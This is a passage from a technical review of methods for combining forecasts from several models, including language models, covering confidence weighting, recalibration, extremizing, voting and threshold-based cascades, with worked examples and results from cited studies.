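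### What overconfidence costs

If the second of the two models above understates its standard deviation by a factor of 1.5, its stated variance is 1.78 when its true variance is 4, and it gets 36% of the weight instead of 20%. When its true variance is 1, its stated variance is 0.44, and it gets 90% instead of 80%. The MSE rises from 0.80 to 0.89, which is still much lower than that of the simple average.

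With a factor of 3, the second model gets 69% of the weight on the cases where it is less accurate. The MSE rises to 1.48, which is higher than that of the simple average. The two methods have equal MSE at a factor of about 2.4.

Overconfidence does not distort the weights if all the models are equally overconfident. Doubling or halving every stated standard deviation leaves the weights unchanged, because the common factor cancels. The weights are distorted when some models are more overconfident than others, and a user who pools models from different developers has little reason to expect equal overconfidence.

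The results are worse when stated confidence is unrelated to the error. Suppose both models have an error variance of 2.5 on every case, but one of them, picked at random for each case, reports 1 and the other reports 4, so each model's reports are right on average. The weights are again 80% and 20%, and the MSE is 1.70, compared with 1.25 for the simple average.

The following table gives the MSE for each situation. The last column uses weights halfway between the inverse-variance weights and equal ones.

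| Stated standard deviations | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weights | Halfway weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Second model's 1.5 times too small | 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Second model's 3 times too small | 1.25 | 1.48 | 1.20 |
| Unrelated to the errors | 1.25 | 1.70 | 1.36 |

### Recalibrating on past cases

If a model is overconfident by a steady factor, we can estimate that factor from past cases. We divide each past error by the standard deviation the model stated for that case, then take the root mean square of these ratios. The result is about 1 for a calibrated model and would be 3 for the second model in the example. Multiplying that model's future standard deviations by 3 restores the right weights.

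This correction needs little data because it estimates only one number per model. With ten past cases and normally distributed errors, each estimated factor is typically off by about 22%. If both models need correcting, the MSE in the example would be roughly 0.86, not far above the ideal 0.80. The correction does not help when a model's stated confidence is unrelated to its error, because multiplying the confidence by a constant leaves it unrelated.

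Stated uncertainty can also be too large. To estimate how much global warming has changed the odds of an extreme event, climate scientists often combine an estimate from weather observations with one from climate models, weighting each by the inverse square of its uncertainty. *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) argues that the variance estimates in one such procedure are probably much too large. A version with corrected uncertainties had a substantially smaller mean squared error.

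The usual tool for probabilities is Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the log-odds, as described in the previous section. A slope below 1 makes forecasts less extreme. Isotonic regression allows any correction that keeps the forecasts in the same order, but it generally needs more data. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026), which studies weekly forecasts for the Nasdaq-100 share index, applies either method to one model only after 26 known outcomes, and to another only after 104. It also uses a simpler correction that can start after four forecasts. This subtracts the model's average log-odds so far and adds the log-odds of the event's long-run frequency, so the forecasts still vary from week to week, but around that long-run value.

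Recalibration can matter more than the choice of combination rule. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to each model's forecasts in three biological domains, fitting it on different cases from those it corrected. The Brier score fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for four models without special training, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for three trained ones. Yuan and colleagues improved the score by 0.010 by averaging ten runs, though on different questions. The scaling barely changed how well the forecasts ranked the cases, so it corrected the probabilities without adding information about which events would happen.

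### Damping the weights

A user with no past cases can still limit the damage from inaccurate stated confidence by moving the weights closer to equal. The halfway weights in the table achieve three quarters of the possible gain when the stated figures are correct, and they still beat the simple average when one model is overconfident by a factor of 3. When confidence is unrelated to error, they do worse than the simple average, but by much less than the full weights do.

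Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the variance has nearly the same effect. It gives an MSE of 0.89 when the stated figures are correct and 1.21 when the second model's are three times too small. *Information-Based Calibration* similarly compares weights based on variance with weights based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that grows only with the logarithm of the variance. The entropy weights penalise uncertain models more smoothly, but neither kind is better in all cases.

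Damping is also justified in principle, because models usually have some error that their stated variances omit, such as error from a wrong assumption. If this hidden error has variance $\tau^2$ and is independent across models, the best weights are proportional to $1/(s_i^2 + \tau^2)$, and they approach equality as $\tau^2$ grows. Suppose two models have stated variances of 1 and 4, and each has a hidden variance of 5. The best weights are then 60% and 40%, which give an MSE of 3.6, compared with 3.75 for the simple average and 4.2 for ordinary inverse-variance weights.

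Simulations in *Aggregating many estimators using estimated weights* (2026) show a similar reversal. They combined many estimates of a quantity, which is close to combining forecasts. Inverse-variance weights had a root mean squared error at least 30% lower than equal weights when the groups behind the estimates were alike, but did about 10% worse when the groups differed.

The amount of damping is best chosen using validation data. Without such data, going halfway seems a sensible default, unless there is reason to think the stated confidence is worthless.

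### Averaging log-odds as a hidden confidence weighting

Averaging the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, of several probabilities and converting the result back to a probability gives every model the same weight on the log-odds scale, but gives extreme forecasts more weight on the probability scale. In this table, the first model's forecast is always 50%.

| Second model | Simple average | Log-odds average | Implied weight on second model |
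|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 55% | 51% |
| 90% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
| 99% | 75% | 91% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 75% | 97% | 94% |

To see why, let $\hat{p}$ be the log-odds average. The gaps between the models' log-odds and that of $\hat{p}$ sum to zero. Write each gap as $g_i(p_i - \hat{p})$, where $g_i$ is the average slope of the log-odds curve between $\hat{p}$ and $p_i$. Solving for $\hat{p}$ gives

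$$\hat{p} = \frac{g_1 p_1 + \dots + g_N p_N}{g_1 + \dots + g_N},$$

an ordinary weighted average. The slope of the curve at a probability q is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at 50%, 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%. Since q(1 − q) is also the expected squared error of a calibrated forecast of q, averaging log-odds is close to inverse-variance weighting, with the distance from 50% as the measure of confidence.

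Averaging log-odds can also give a larger squared error than the models have on average. If one model's forecast is 50%, another's is 99.9% and the event does not happen, the log-odds average has a squared error of 0.94, while the models' squared errors average 0.62. The simple average can never have a larger squared error than the models' average. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that the proof of this does not carry over to the log-odds average, because the Brier score is not a convex function of the log-odds. A forecast of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds and overrides all the others, so users have to cap the probabilities first.

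The extra weight on extreme forecasts can help when the moderate forecast is the faulty one. *Agentic Forecasting* runs its system five times per question. If four runs say 95% and the fifth fails and returns 50%, the simple average drops by 9 percentage points and the log-odds average by only about 4.

### Extremizing

Any average of probabilities, including the log-odds average, lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the right combined forecast is sometimes outside that range. Suppose three models each start from even odds, see different and independent evidence, and arrive at 70%. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds from independent evidence add up, so the right forecast given all three pieces of evidence is 93%. If the three models had seen the same evidence, the right forecast would still be 70%.

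Extremizing moves a combined forecast away from the middle to allow for this. The common formula multiplies the average log-odds by a factor d:

$$\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = \frac{d}{N}\sum_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

A factor of 1 gives the plain log-odds average, and a factor of N treats the evidence as fully independent. With $d = \sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73), three forecasts of 70% become 81%. Satopää et al. (2014) trace the technique back to Karmarkar in 1978 and cite a study in which it improved average forecasts of international events.

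A second argument for extremizing is that random error pulls the average forecast towards 50%. If a forecaster with perfect judgement would say 95%, one prone to random error can be at most 5 points too high but as much as 95 points too low. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron and colleagues, 2014) makes this argument and notes that it does not apply to the median or, arguably, to the average of log-odds.

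The argument from separate evidence also holds for numerical forecasts. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average does not behave like a forecast based on the forecasters' pooled information, and that it needs to be extremized, or moved away from the long-run mean. The earlier example from Wallis, which gave the average a weight of 1.5 and the public estimate a weight of −0.5, makes this kind of adjustment.

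The combined forecast depends on which probability the average is moved away from. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time and three models all forecast 20%. Each has found evidence that the event is more likely than usual, so the combined forecast should probably be above 20%. The formula above instead moves it away from 50%, down to 8%. Stretching the log-odds away from the 10% base rate by the same factor gives 31%. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), uses the base rate in this way, as the prior, and shows that moving the average away from it by a constant factor substantially improves the guaranteed performance, provided that each additional expert's information adds less than the last.

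Experiments with language models have given mixed results on whether rescaling the log-odds helps. *AIA Forecaster* took the factor of √3 from work by Neyman and Roughgarden instead of fitting it to the test questions. It reports these results on one set from ForecastBench, with ten forecasts per question.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| Log-odds average, extremized by √3 | 0.1085 |
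| Simple average, extremized by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Simple average, Platt scaling fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Simple average, Platt scaling fitted on an older benchmark | 0.1104 |

Most of the gain evidently comes from extremizing, since the simple average did slightly better than the log-odds average after both were extremized. There is no score for the log-odds average without extremizing. The fixed factor also beat a correction fitted on different questions, which suggests that a correction fitted on one set of questions can do worse than a rule of thumb when applied to another.

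A year later, Yuan and colleagues found that Platt scaling made the Brier score of their GPT-5.1 forecaster 1.7% worse. Extremizing helps when forecasts are too close to 50% and hurts otherwise, and the number of models is not enough to tell which will happen. It always worsens individual forecasts that are on the wrong side of 50%. Because extremizing is a form of recalibration, forecasters should use past cases to decide whether to apply it.

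### Experiments that take the confidence away

A fair test of confidence weighting keeps the forecasts the same and changes only the weights. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, came close to this with two tasks. Their rule is a logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_H x_H + \beta_M x_M)}}.$$

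Here $x_H$ is the human's confidence, positive if they chose the first option and negative if they chose the second, and $x_M$ is the same for the machine. The coefficients $\beta$ are estimated from other cases and held fixed, so a member's influence is its estimated weight multiplied by its confidence on the current case. For the comparison, the researchers set every confidence to 1, leaving only the estimated weights.

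In the first task, 145 people and five image classifiers sorted 1,200 noisy images into 16 categories. The people rated their confidence as low, medium or high. On the noisier versions of the images, which had 7,239 human judgments, leaving out confidence made no significant difference to teams of humans and machines, while teams of only machines did better without it.

In the second task, 171 neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 had to pick which of two versions of a research abstract had the real results. The task used 100 abstracts and produced 503 human judgments. A language model's confidence was the difference in how predictable the two versions were to it. This time, removing the confidence made the teams significantly less accurate. Adding a human improved every team of models when confidence was included, even though the models were more accurate than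 the humans, but the improvement was no longer significant when confidence was removed.

Confidence was informative in the second task, where the neuroscientists were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low, 67% when it was moderate and 82% when it was high. Yáñez and colleagues chose this task because they already knew that confidence was related to accuracy in it, so the results show what happens under favourable conditions. Their significance tests also treat the teams as independent observations, but the 15 possible teams in this task are drawn from the same four members and judged the same abstracts, so the evidence is weaker than the tests imply.

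Damping the confidence ratings by moving them all towards 1 by an adjustable amount did no better than using the original ratings, even at the best setting. This is unsurprising because the original ratings were already informative.

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) describes confidence-weighted voting as the theoretically optimal way to combine votes, rather than forecasts, if the confidence ratings are independent and accurate. On a two-way choice, each vote should then count in proportion to the log-odds that it is right, which is 1.39 for a confidence of 80% and 2.94 for 95%.

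Tian and colleagues' judges were far from accurate about themselves, and weighting by confidence gained nothing.

| Voting method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 80.00% | 10.8 points |
| Weighted by confidence | 80.00% | 10.4 points |
| Weighted by square root of confidence | 80.00% | 10.4 points |
| Weighted by confidence and inverse entropy | 81.71% | 8.5 points |

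The tie arose because most models clustered at high confidence, and a vote at 95% counts only 1.2 times as much as one at 80%. Six judges can outweigh eight only if their average confidence is more than a third higher. Weighting by inverse entropy spreads the weights much more. If it uses the entropy of a two-way choice, a vote at 95% counts about three times as much as one at 80%. But its improvement of 1.71 points is only six pairs out of 350, which could easily be luck. A language model that read the judges' explanations as well as their votes reached 86.29%, so the explanations were probably more useful than the confidence ratings.

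*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks and weighted each answer by the model's own confidence rating. Weighting by either a three-level rating or a score from 0 to 10 beat majority voting, and the score did best. But the prompt for the majority vote did not ask for confidence. Asking for a rating may have changed the answers, so the weighting may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers call the result illustrative.

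Using stated confidence can also raise accuracy while leaving the combined probability far too high. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that using each model's full set of answer probabilities, instead of only its top answer, improved on majority voting by 8.4 points. Learning how much to trust each model added another 5.5, for an accuracy of 76.9%. However, the combined forecast's average confidence was 99.1%. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than independent models would, and the rule counted each agreement as independent evidence.

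*Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation* found that weighting people's rankings by their confidence did not improve the combined ranking in a NASA survival exercise, where participants ranked items by importance. This is probably because participants' confidence did not accurately predict whether they were right.

Most of these comparisons involve choosing an answer, and there is less evidence on numerical forecasts. *In-Context Learning for System Identification* uses the inverse-variance formula to combine numerical predictions of the output of simulated physical systems. Its network can read only 400 time steps of a system's history at once, so the researchers gave it many overlapping stretches of a longer record and weighted each prediction by its stated precision. Over 320 systems, the average root mean squared error was 0.038, compared with 0.048 for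 a different network that compressed the long record before reading it.

This does not show that the weights helped, because the two methods use different networks and the researchers did not report a simple average of the same predictions. The formula also assumes independent errors, but neighbouring stretches share 399 of their 400 time steps. A record of 16,000 steps contains 15,601 such stretches. If they all had the same stated standard deviation, the formula would give a combined standard deviation 125 times smaller. The weights may still be reasonable even if the combined uncertainty is not. If the stated uncertainties were nearly equal, the weighted average would be almost the same as the simple average.

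## Switching between models at a threshold

A confidence-weighted average gives every model some weight on every case, but a thresholded rule gives some models no weight. One such rule, described in the first section, uses the most confident model alone if its stated standard deviation is small enough.

### Four kinds of rule

The storm from the first section illustrates the main designs. Models A, B and C forecast 90, 100 and 120 knots, with stated standard deviations of 5, 10 and 20 knots.

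In screening, the user scores each model on past cases, removes every model whose error exceeds a set maximum and averages the rest. A's past MSE was 400, and B's and C's were 100 each. With a maximum of 200, A drops out, and the forecasts from B and C average 110 knots. The selection stays the same for every storm until the user scores the models again.

A cascade goes through the models in order and uses the first forecast whose model's confidence passes the threshold. If A comes first, B is the fallback and the limit on A's standard deviation is 6 knots, the cascade uses A's forecast of 90 knots. If A's standard deviation were 7 knots, it would use B's forecast of 100 knots. Cascades are popular when a later model takes much more compute than an earlier one, because in many cases the later model doesn't have to run.

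Another kind of rule averages the forecasts unless the models' uncertainties differ enough, in which case it uses only the model with the smallest variance. Model A's stated variance is 25 and the others' are 100 and 400, so the next smallest is four times A's. A rule that switches at a ratio of 3 uses A alone, and one that switches at 5 keeps the average of 103.3 knots.

The AIA Forecaster uses the average forecast unless a supervising model revises it with high confidence. Suppose the supervising model finds a new reading from a reconnaissance aircraft and revises the forecast to 85 knots. The final forecast is 85 knots if the model rates its confidence as high, and otherwise the average, 103.3 knots. Unlike the other designs, this rule can produce a forecast outside the range of the original forecasts, as 85 is here.

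### What switching does to error

The two models from the previous section have independent, unbiased errors, with variances of 1 and 4 on half of the cases and 4 and 1 on the other half. The table adds a rule that always uses the model with the lower stated uncertainty.

| Stated standard deviations | Simple average | Inverse-variance weights | Switch to the more certain model |
|---|---|---|---|
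| Correct | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Second model's 1.5 times too small | 1.25 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Second model's 3 times too small | 1.25 | 1.48 | 2.50 |
| Unrelated to the errors | 1.25 | 1.70 | 2.50 |

When the stated figures are correct, switching always selects the model with a variance of 1. Its forecast beats the simple average but not the weighted one, because the discarded forecast still contains some information.

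Switching depends only on which model states the smaller standard deviation, so mild overconfidence does no harm. The MSE stays at 1.00 as long as the second model understates its standard deviation by a factor of less than 2. Above 2, that model always states the smaller standard deviation, so the rule uses it on every case and the MSE jumps to 2.50. The weighted average's MSE rises more gradually, from 1.03 at a factor of 1.9 to 1.12 at 2.1.

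Averaging by default can limit the loss of accuracy. In the example, one variance is always four times the other. A rule that averages the forecasts unless the ratio exceeds 3 always switches to a single model, with an MSE of 1.00. If the threshold is 5, the rule never switches, and the MSE is 1.25.

If the second model's standard deviations are 3 times too small, its stated variance is 0.44 on the cases where it is the worse model, against 1 for the other model. The ratio of 2.25 is below the threshold of 3, so both rules average the forecasts. On the cases where the second model is better, the ratio is 36, and both rules correctly switch to it. The MSE is 1.13, against 2.50 for the rule that always switches. If the standard deviations are 4 times too small, the threshold no longer prevents switching to the worse model, and the MSE is again 2.50.

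Switching beats simple averaging only if the rule identifies the better model very reliably. Suppose two models have independent errors with variances 1 and 4. If the rule picks the better one with probability p, the MSE is p + 4(1 − p), which is below the simple average's 1.25 only when p exceeds 92%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging is less effective, and p only has to exceed 75%. If the errors are independent but the variances are 1 and 9, p has to exceed 81%.

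Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, studied the same choice in people who had their own estimate and somebody else's. They found that averaging was the better strategy under a wide range of conditions. Choosing one estimate works better when one judge is much more accurate and people can tell which one. Many participants chose one estimate, often when averaging would have worked better.

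### Where to put the threshold

The best switching point depends on how correlated the models' errors are. If two models have independent errors, the better one alone is more accurate than the average when the other's error variance is more than three times its own. This is equivalent to the earlier limit of 1.73 on the ratio of standard deviations. The limit is lower if the errors are positively correlated.

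Screening has a similar limit. Suppose N models each have an error variance of 1, every pair has error correlation r, and the variance of their average is A = r + (1 − r)/N. Adding a model whose standard deviation is k changes the variance of the average to

$$\frac{N^2 A + k^2 + 2Nrk}{(N+1)^2}.$$

This is an improvement only if $k^2 + 2Nrk < (2N+1)A$. The last column of the table gives the limit for a sixth model.

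| Error correlation | Use the better of two models alone when the other's MSE is more than | Drop a sixth model when its MSE is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 times as large | 2.20 times the others' |
| 0.5 | 1.70 times as large | 1.18 times the others' |
| 0.9 | 1.11 times as large | 1.02 times the others' |

A threshold that works well for one group of models can work badly for another. In the example with variances of 1 and 4, using a threshold of 5 instead of 3 raises the MSE by 0.25 when the errors are independent, and by 0.75, from 1.00 to 1.75, when their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, no weighted average of the two models can have an MSE below 1.00, so switching to the better model does as well as any weighted average could.

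A user who doesn't know the correlation can try several thresholds on validation data and keep the best. This needs a lot of data, because two thresholds give different forecasts only for cases whose variance ratio falls between them. If 20 of 200 past cases have a ratio between 3 and 5, only those 20 help the user choose between these two thresholds. In the example with independent errors, switching reduces the squared error by 0.25 on average, but for normally distributed errors this difference has a standard deviation of about 2 across cases. It would take about 260 cases in the relevant range for the expected gain to be twice its standard error.

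The best threshold can also vary widely between tasks. In *Believe Your Model*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-8B answer every question in five reasoning benchmarks 256 times. They took a confidence-weighted vote among only the most confident answers, and tried every cut-off in steps of one percentage point. The best share of answers to keep was 6%, 9%, 36%, 42% or 96%, depending on the benchmark.

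Some of this variation is probably noise. Several of the benchmarks have only 30 questions, and the researchers found the best cut-offs on the same questions they used for scoring. The votes also came from one model answering repeatedly, and its answers may share more mistakes than forecasts from several models would. Still, no single cut-off is close to the best on all five benchmarks.

A rough threshold can nevertheless be better than none. Yang and colleagues used a fixed rule that kept the more confident half of the answers, which raised the accuracy of the weighted vote from 73.3% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1-8B and from 74.1% to 75.2% for Qwen3-32B. Fitting the cut-off to each question's spread of confidence raised accuracy further, to 76.6% and 75.8% respectively.

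Two reasonable methods can give different thresholds for the same choice. In *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles*, Jewson and Hawkins (2018) consider when to use the average of several climate models and when to ignore it and forecast no change. Their rule uses the average if the predicted change is large enough relative to its uncertainty. For ten independent models, the threshold for this ratio was 0.73 in their earlier simulations, but it is 0.51 under the Bayesian Information Criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. At a ratio of 0.6, only the Bayesian Information Criterion would favor using the average.

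Correlation between the models matters here too. When Jewson and Hawkins applied the criterion to 14 models of UK winter rainfall and assumed a correlation of 0.75, the forecasts did not cross the threshold until about 2025. In their simulations, for ratios between 0.73 and 2.02, moving the average part of the way towards zero was more accurate than either using it in full or ignoring it.

### Dropping the weaker models

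Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations*, tuned a screening threshold on far more data than most users have. They combined eight standard methods (seven for yearly data) on 95,000 series from the M4 competition. To set the weights, they used 80,000 simulated series to learn how well each method's prediction intervals perform on series with particular features, such as strong seasonality. The threshold is a fraction of the largest weight, and a method stays in the combination for a given series if its weight is at least that fraction. A threshold of 0 keeps every method, and 1 keeps only the method with the best predicted performance.

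On the simulated series, the error fell and then rose as the threshold increased, because low thresholds kept poor methods in the average and high thresholds lost the benefit of averaging. The best threshold was 0.3 when the remaining methods had equal weights and 0.2 when they had unequal weights. A lower threshold makes sense with unequal weights because weak methods already count for less. The table gives the results on the M4 series; lower is better for both measures.

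| Forecast | Error of 95% intervals | Error of central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing alone | 15.03 | 1.61 |
| Simple average of all methods | 16.16 | 1.70 |
| Simple average after screening | 14.29 | 1.49 |
| Weighted average of all methods | 14.16 | 1.48 |
| Weighted average after screening | 14.26 | 1.48 |

Screening cut the simple average's interval error by 12%. It had room to help because one method's interval error was 40.3 and the average of all the methods did worse than exponential smoothing alone. But weighting all the methods without a threshold did about as well, and adding a threshold to the weighting made little difference. Wang, Kang and colleagues favour using both weights and a threshold because that version had a significantly better average rank across the series, although its mean interval error was slightly higher than without screening.

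The user can also set the threshold with a statistical test. The model confidence set, a procedure by Hansen and colleagues, tests whether all the models could be equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the procedure removes the worst model and tests again, until the remaining models are statistically indistinguishable. Two studies of population data used this procedure and reached opposite conclusions.

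Shang and Haberman (2018), in *Model confidence sets and forecast combination*, started with 17 models of Japanese death rates at ages 60 and over. They screened the models on forecasts for 1996 to 2005, averaged the remaining models with equal weights and tested that average on 2006 to 2015. For comparison, they weighted all 17 models by the inverse of their past errors. The errors below are root mean squared errors multiplied by 100.

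| National data | Screened | All 17, weighted by past error | Plat model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.54 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| Men | 0.71 | 1.37 | 0.65 |

Despite this apparently large gain from screening, only one model remained at the national level, so there was nothing to average. The same happened in about half of the 47 prefectures. The procedure had also removed the Plat model, which was more accurate in the test years for both sexes than the model it kept. Shang and Haberman did not report a simple average of all 17 models, so their results cannot show whether screening beats equal weights.

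*Synergy in fertility forecasting* (Shang and Booth, 2020) compared a simple average with a screened average, using six models of birth rates in 17 countries. Over horizons of one to 20 years, the median error was 0.96 for the simple average and 1.07 for the screened average. The simple average gave better central forecasts at every horizon. Weights based on past errors performed as well as equal weights.

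Shang and Booth blame the procedure's 85% confidence level and suggest that a higher one would have selected more accurate models. But as Hansen and colleagues define the level, raising it means that removing a model requires stronger evidence, so the procedure keeps more models. Keeping more models might well have helped by bringing the result closer to the simple average.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the mortality models varied much more in accuracy than the fertility models. The mortality models' errors ranged from 0.33 to 4.20 for women nationally, so any average that included all of them was at a disadvantage. The fertility models' median errors ranged only from 1.00 to 1.24, so the models that screening dropped were not much worse than the rest and could still have cancelled some of the others' errors.

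### Why a threshold can misjudge single cases

Even when a threshold works well on average, the forecast jumps when the measured quantity crosses it, so nearly identical cases can get very different forecasts, as in the storm example. If the errors are independent and the rule switches at a variance ratio of 3, this jump does not by itself raise the average error, because the simple average and the better model are equally accurate at that ratio.

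At that ratio, the rule also falls furthest behind inverse-variance weighting. If the better model's variance is 1, both of the rule's options have an MSE of 1.00, while inverse-variance weighting has an MSE of 0.75.

The jumps are worse when models report confidence in round numbers. If a language model often reports a confidence of exactly 80%, raising the threshold from 80% to 81% changes how all those cases are handled at once. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which tests cascades for detecting false statements in AI output, notes that such ties can make the share of cases passed on differ from the target.

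A deeper problem affects any rule that looks at only one model's confidence. Low confidence in one model is no evidence that another would do better. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, work out the best possible rule for a two-model cascade that classifies cases. It passes a case x from model 1 to model 2 when

$$P(\text{model 2 is right} \mid x) - P(\text{model 1 is right} \mid x) > c,$$

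where c is the cost of running model 2, expressed as a loss of accuracy. A threshold on model 1's confidence uses only one of the two probabilities. It works as well as the best rule if both put the cases in the same order, for example because model 2 is equally reliable on every case.

The same logic applies to squared error. Suppose half the cases are hard, and model 1 has an error variance of 1 on easy cases and 4 on hard ones. The rule uses model 1 on easy cases and model 2 on hard ones. Model 2 has an MSE of 3 overall, but its errors can be split between easy and hard cases in different ways.

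| Model 2's error variance (easy, hard) | Model 1 alone | Model 2 alone | Cascade | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| 1, 5 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 |

Model 1's confidence is perfectly accurate in both rows, but the cascade helps in only one. It does harm in the other, where both models are less accurate on the same cases, because the rule uses model 2 for exactly those cases. Assuming independent errors, the simple average beats the cascade in both rows, and its accuracy does not depend on how model 2's errors are distributed across cases.

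Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which a confidence threshold can go wrong. Model 2 may be a specialist that is good at only some kinds of case. The correct answers may be partly random, so neither model can do well on the cases where model 1 has low confidence. Or conditions may have changed since training, so model 1's confidence is no longer reliable. In forecasting, the second problem arises when an event is close to a coin toss. A forecast of 50% then indicates low confidence, but replacing it with another model's forecast will not help.

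One remedy is to compare both models' confidence. This defeats the purpose of a cascade, because the model that needs more compute has to run on every case. But someone combining forecasts usually has all of them already, and so has little reason to look at only one model's confidence.

Cascades save money, so their results should be judged on cost as well as accuracy. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that calibrates a small language model and accepts its answer if its confidence is at least as high as the large model's average accuracy. Otherwise the cascade runs the large model, and combines the two answers if calibration data suggest that this helps. Calibration allows a lower bound on the accuracy of the accepted answers. If the threshold is 79%, the average calibration error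 is 3 points and the small model answers half of the questions, the bound guarantees an accuracy of at least 73% on those questions (79 − 3/0.5). The argument that the large model's average accuracy is a nearly optimal threshold assumes that the large model's error rate does not vary with the small model's confidence, which was false in the example above.

Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the averages with Ministral-3-8B as the small model and Gemma-4-26B as the large one were as follows.

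| Method | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 67.0% | 8 |
| Large model alone | 69.1% | 26 |
| Threshold, then combine if useful | 70.4% | 21.7 |
| Always combine both | 70.8% | 34 |

On all six benchmarks, always combining the models was slightly more accurate than switching between them at a threshold. Switching cost 36% less, but that saving disappears if the user has already paid for both forecasts.

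Some models' confidence is not useful for switching at any threshold. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) measured how uncertain small models were about each word they produced and found the same near-zero uncertainty for right and wrong answers. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on 2,100 grading decisions, passing those in which a small model was less confident to a large one. For one of three pairs of models, no threshold came close to the large model's accuracy at a lower cost, because the small model's confidence ratings varied too little.

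Even when a model's confidence is useful, the best threshold for switching differs between tasks. The cascades in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* start with the strongest model and pass the cases where it is least confident to another model. Passing on 20–30% of cases gave the highest accuracy for three types of false statement, but passing on any cases made the results worse for another type.

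### Replacing the average with a confident revision

The AIA Forecaster avoids part of the problem with cascades because its supervising model rates its confidence that it has revised the existing forecasts in the right direction. *AIA Forecaster* compares this rule with several other ways of turning ten forecasts into one, using the same ForecastBench questions as the extremizing results in the previous section.

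| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Language model reads the ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.1142 |
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| New searches, keeping only high-confidence revisions | 0.1125 |

When a language model chose among the forecasts, its pick was no better than one drawn at random, which scored 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another. A language model allowed to write its own forecast also did worse than the simple average. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it tended to overweight outliers.

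The version with new searches and a confidence threshold that filtered revisions scored best, beating the simple average by 0.0015, or 1.3%. The median beat the simple average by only 0.0002. The new searches, the threshold or both could explain the best version's lead. The language model that wrote its own forecast had neither, so comparing it with the best version does not separate their effects.

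Two tests would separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the new searches. Keeping every revision made after the new searches, whatever its rating, would show what the threshold adds. Applying the same threshold to revisions made without new searches would show whether it works on the original evidence alone. *AIA Forecaster* reports neither test, so the threshold may have blocked many bad revisions, or the searches may have been so useful that keeping every revision would have scored even better.

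The published figures limit how large the effect could be. The system's final forecast beat all ten original forecasts on 3.8% of questions. An average of the ten cannot do that on a yes/no question, because it is never closer to the outcome than the closest of them. So the system must have used a revision on at least 3.8% of questions, and the overall gain of 0.0015 amounts to an average improvement of at most about 0.04 on the questions where it did.

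The gain could also be partly luck. The two scores for a randomly drawn forecast differ by 0.0017, more than the gain. That difference overstates the uncertainty, because a single forecast is noisier than an average of ten, but the comparison of methods has no confidence intervals. Extremizing the simple average by a fixed factor improved the score on the same questions by 0.0064, over four times as much, without a supervising model or new searches.

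## Choosing the weights or the model separately for each case

A threshold on one model's confidence can misjudge a case because it doesn't account for how well the other models will do. The alternative is to predict every model's error from features of the case known before the outcome, then use those predictions to set the weights or pick a model. For example, model A might do well on storms over open ocean and badly on storms near land, and model B the reverse. A's average past error combines both kinds of storm, and its stated standard deviation may be the same for both, but the storm's distance from land would distinguish them.

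A feature helps in choosing the weights only if it predicts the models' errors relative to each other. Suppose model A's error variance is 1 on easy storms and 4 on hard ones, while model B's is 2 and 8. If the errors are independent, the best weights are 67% for A and 33% for B on both kinds of storm, so a feature that identified every hard storm would not change the combined forecast.

### How a system learns the weights

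The best-known method is Montero-Manso and colleagues' FFORMA (Feature-based Forecast Model Averaging), which came second in the M4 competition. It used 42 features of each time series to weight nine standard forecasting methods. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to ten time-series foundation models, which are general forecasting models pretrained on very large datasets. Five of the ten are different sizes of the paper's own model, also called Toto 2.0.

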